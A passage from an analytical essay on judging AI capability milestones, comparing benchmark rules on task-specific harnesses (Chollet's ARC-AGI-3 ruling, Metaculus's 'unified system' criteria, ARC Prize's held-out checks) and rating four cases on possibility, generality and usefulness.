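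Other evidence points the opposite way. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. Astra is far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol and still gained 37 points from the adapter. Evidently, a stronger model doesn't make up for a harness that lacks something the task requires, such as memory.

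Harnesses probably matter less for a task once models can do it comfortably. But a milestone is usually something models could not do before, so a harness can often still decide the outcome. It will therefore remain worth asking whether people fitted the harness to the task when judging new milestones.

### How existing rules draw the line

After OpenAI published its higher ARC-AGI-3 scores for Sol, François Chollet decided what to allow on the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the provider's interface could turn them on. He acknowledged that using different settings for each provider could make comparisons less equal, but thought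 this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

The forecasting site Metaculus has an older rule with a similar purpose. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set out four tests that one system must pass:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to;
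- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while playing. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each specialized for one test.

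Chollet's distinction depends on why somebody made a part and who can use it, while the Metaculus condition depends on whether one system can do all the tasks. The two criteria usually give the same result.

| Set-up | Metaculus condition | Chollet's line |
|---|---|---|
| A separate hand-built harness for each test | Excluded | Excluded |
| Retained reasoning and compaction, as in Astra's adapter | Allowed | Allowed |
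| A company's private harness, used unchanged for everything | Allowed | Not clearly allowed, because outsiders can't use it |
| A setting developed for ARC-AGI-3 and later offered to everyone | Allowed if the same system also passes the other tests | Excluded |

Chollet's line is easier to apply to a single benchmark score, since a judge can look up when a setting became available and what else people use it for. The Metaculus condition is a more direct test of generality, but it can't be used to judge a system that has attempted only one kind of task. Its limits on SAT exams and hours of play also restrict what Chollet would call experience, which a rule about harnesses can't do. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so that limit could keep the question open whatever harness people use. In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival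 of a qualifying system was September 2027.

ARC Prize has two further rules that act as rough tests of reusability. Under one, a commercial model can generally appear on the verified leaderboard only if its provider's interface earns over $10 million a month. The reasoning is that customers with many different needs push the provider to make the model good at more than a benchmark. The rule makes it less likely that a model is good only at the games, but a large provider could still train on thousands of similar games.

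The other rule applies when ARC Prize checks an outside team's harness. ARC Prize runs the harness on the semi-private games and normally accepts the result only if the score is within 15 points of the public one. This held-out test would catch a replay harness. It is much less strict for low scores, because a harness that falls from 14% on the public games to zero on the semi-private ones is still within 15 points.

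### Separate verdicts on four cases

The objections show that reusability can't substitute for possibility or usefulness, but they don't show that it is irrelevant. The four cases below differ on each of these three criteria.

**AlphaEvolve** does well on all three within its range, although people often supplied hints and some of the improvements were tiny.

The Duke harness is more general than the contrast between TR87 and BP35 suggests. Four of the Duke researchers have an early entry on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, probably using the same harness or a closely related one, with a self-reported score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on each of the three games the harness was built for, it would have averaged about 43% on the other 22. If the team had not tuned the harness on those 22 games, it carried over to them to a meaningful extent.

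Astra with the adapter has the best evidence of generality within one kind of task, because the adapter contains no advice about any of the 55 semi-private games the ARC Prize Foundation lists. It is harder to call Astra useful, because its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person who finished the game. The adapter is useful to developers, since it raised the score and lowered the cost.

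For the unit-distance disproof, OpenAI reported no tailoring to the problem but didn't say how many other problems it tried, which is almost the reverse of the AlphaEvolve case.

| | AlphaEvolve | Duke harness | Astra with the adapter | Unit-distance disproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people made for the task | Evaluator, starting program and often hints | A harness aimed at three public games | Nothing specific to the games | Only the problem statement, on OpenAI's word |
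| Fit to a model | Google's own models; others untested | A later version helped several companies' models | Needs OpenAI's interface | One OpenAI model |
| Use on other problems | The same loop on 67 problems, on the developers' word | A large gain on one unseen game and none on another | The same harness on 55 semi-private games | The same model on other Erdős problems, results unpublished |
| Record of success | 23 improvements in 67 problems | Probably about 50% on the public games | 99.9% on the semi-private games | One success, number of attempts unknown |
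| What the model made for itself | Search programs | Code to search its record of moves | Notes and shorthand for each game | The proof |
| **Possibility** | Shown, by constructions that anyone can check | Shown for TR87, with code and a record of moves | Shown for learning unfamiliar games | Shown, by a valid proof |
| **Generality** | Strong for constructions that a program can score, weak elsewhere | Moderate for similar games, with a modest gain in NetHack | Very strong for similar games, untested elsewhere by this score | Plausible, but the success rate is unknown |
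| **Usefulness** | High for mathematicians with suitable problems | Low for the game results, higher for the searchable record | Low for the game results, high for the adapter's features | High for research on this problem, unknown for others |
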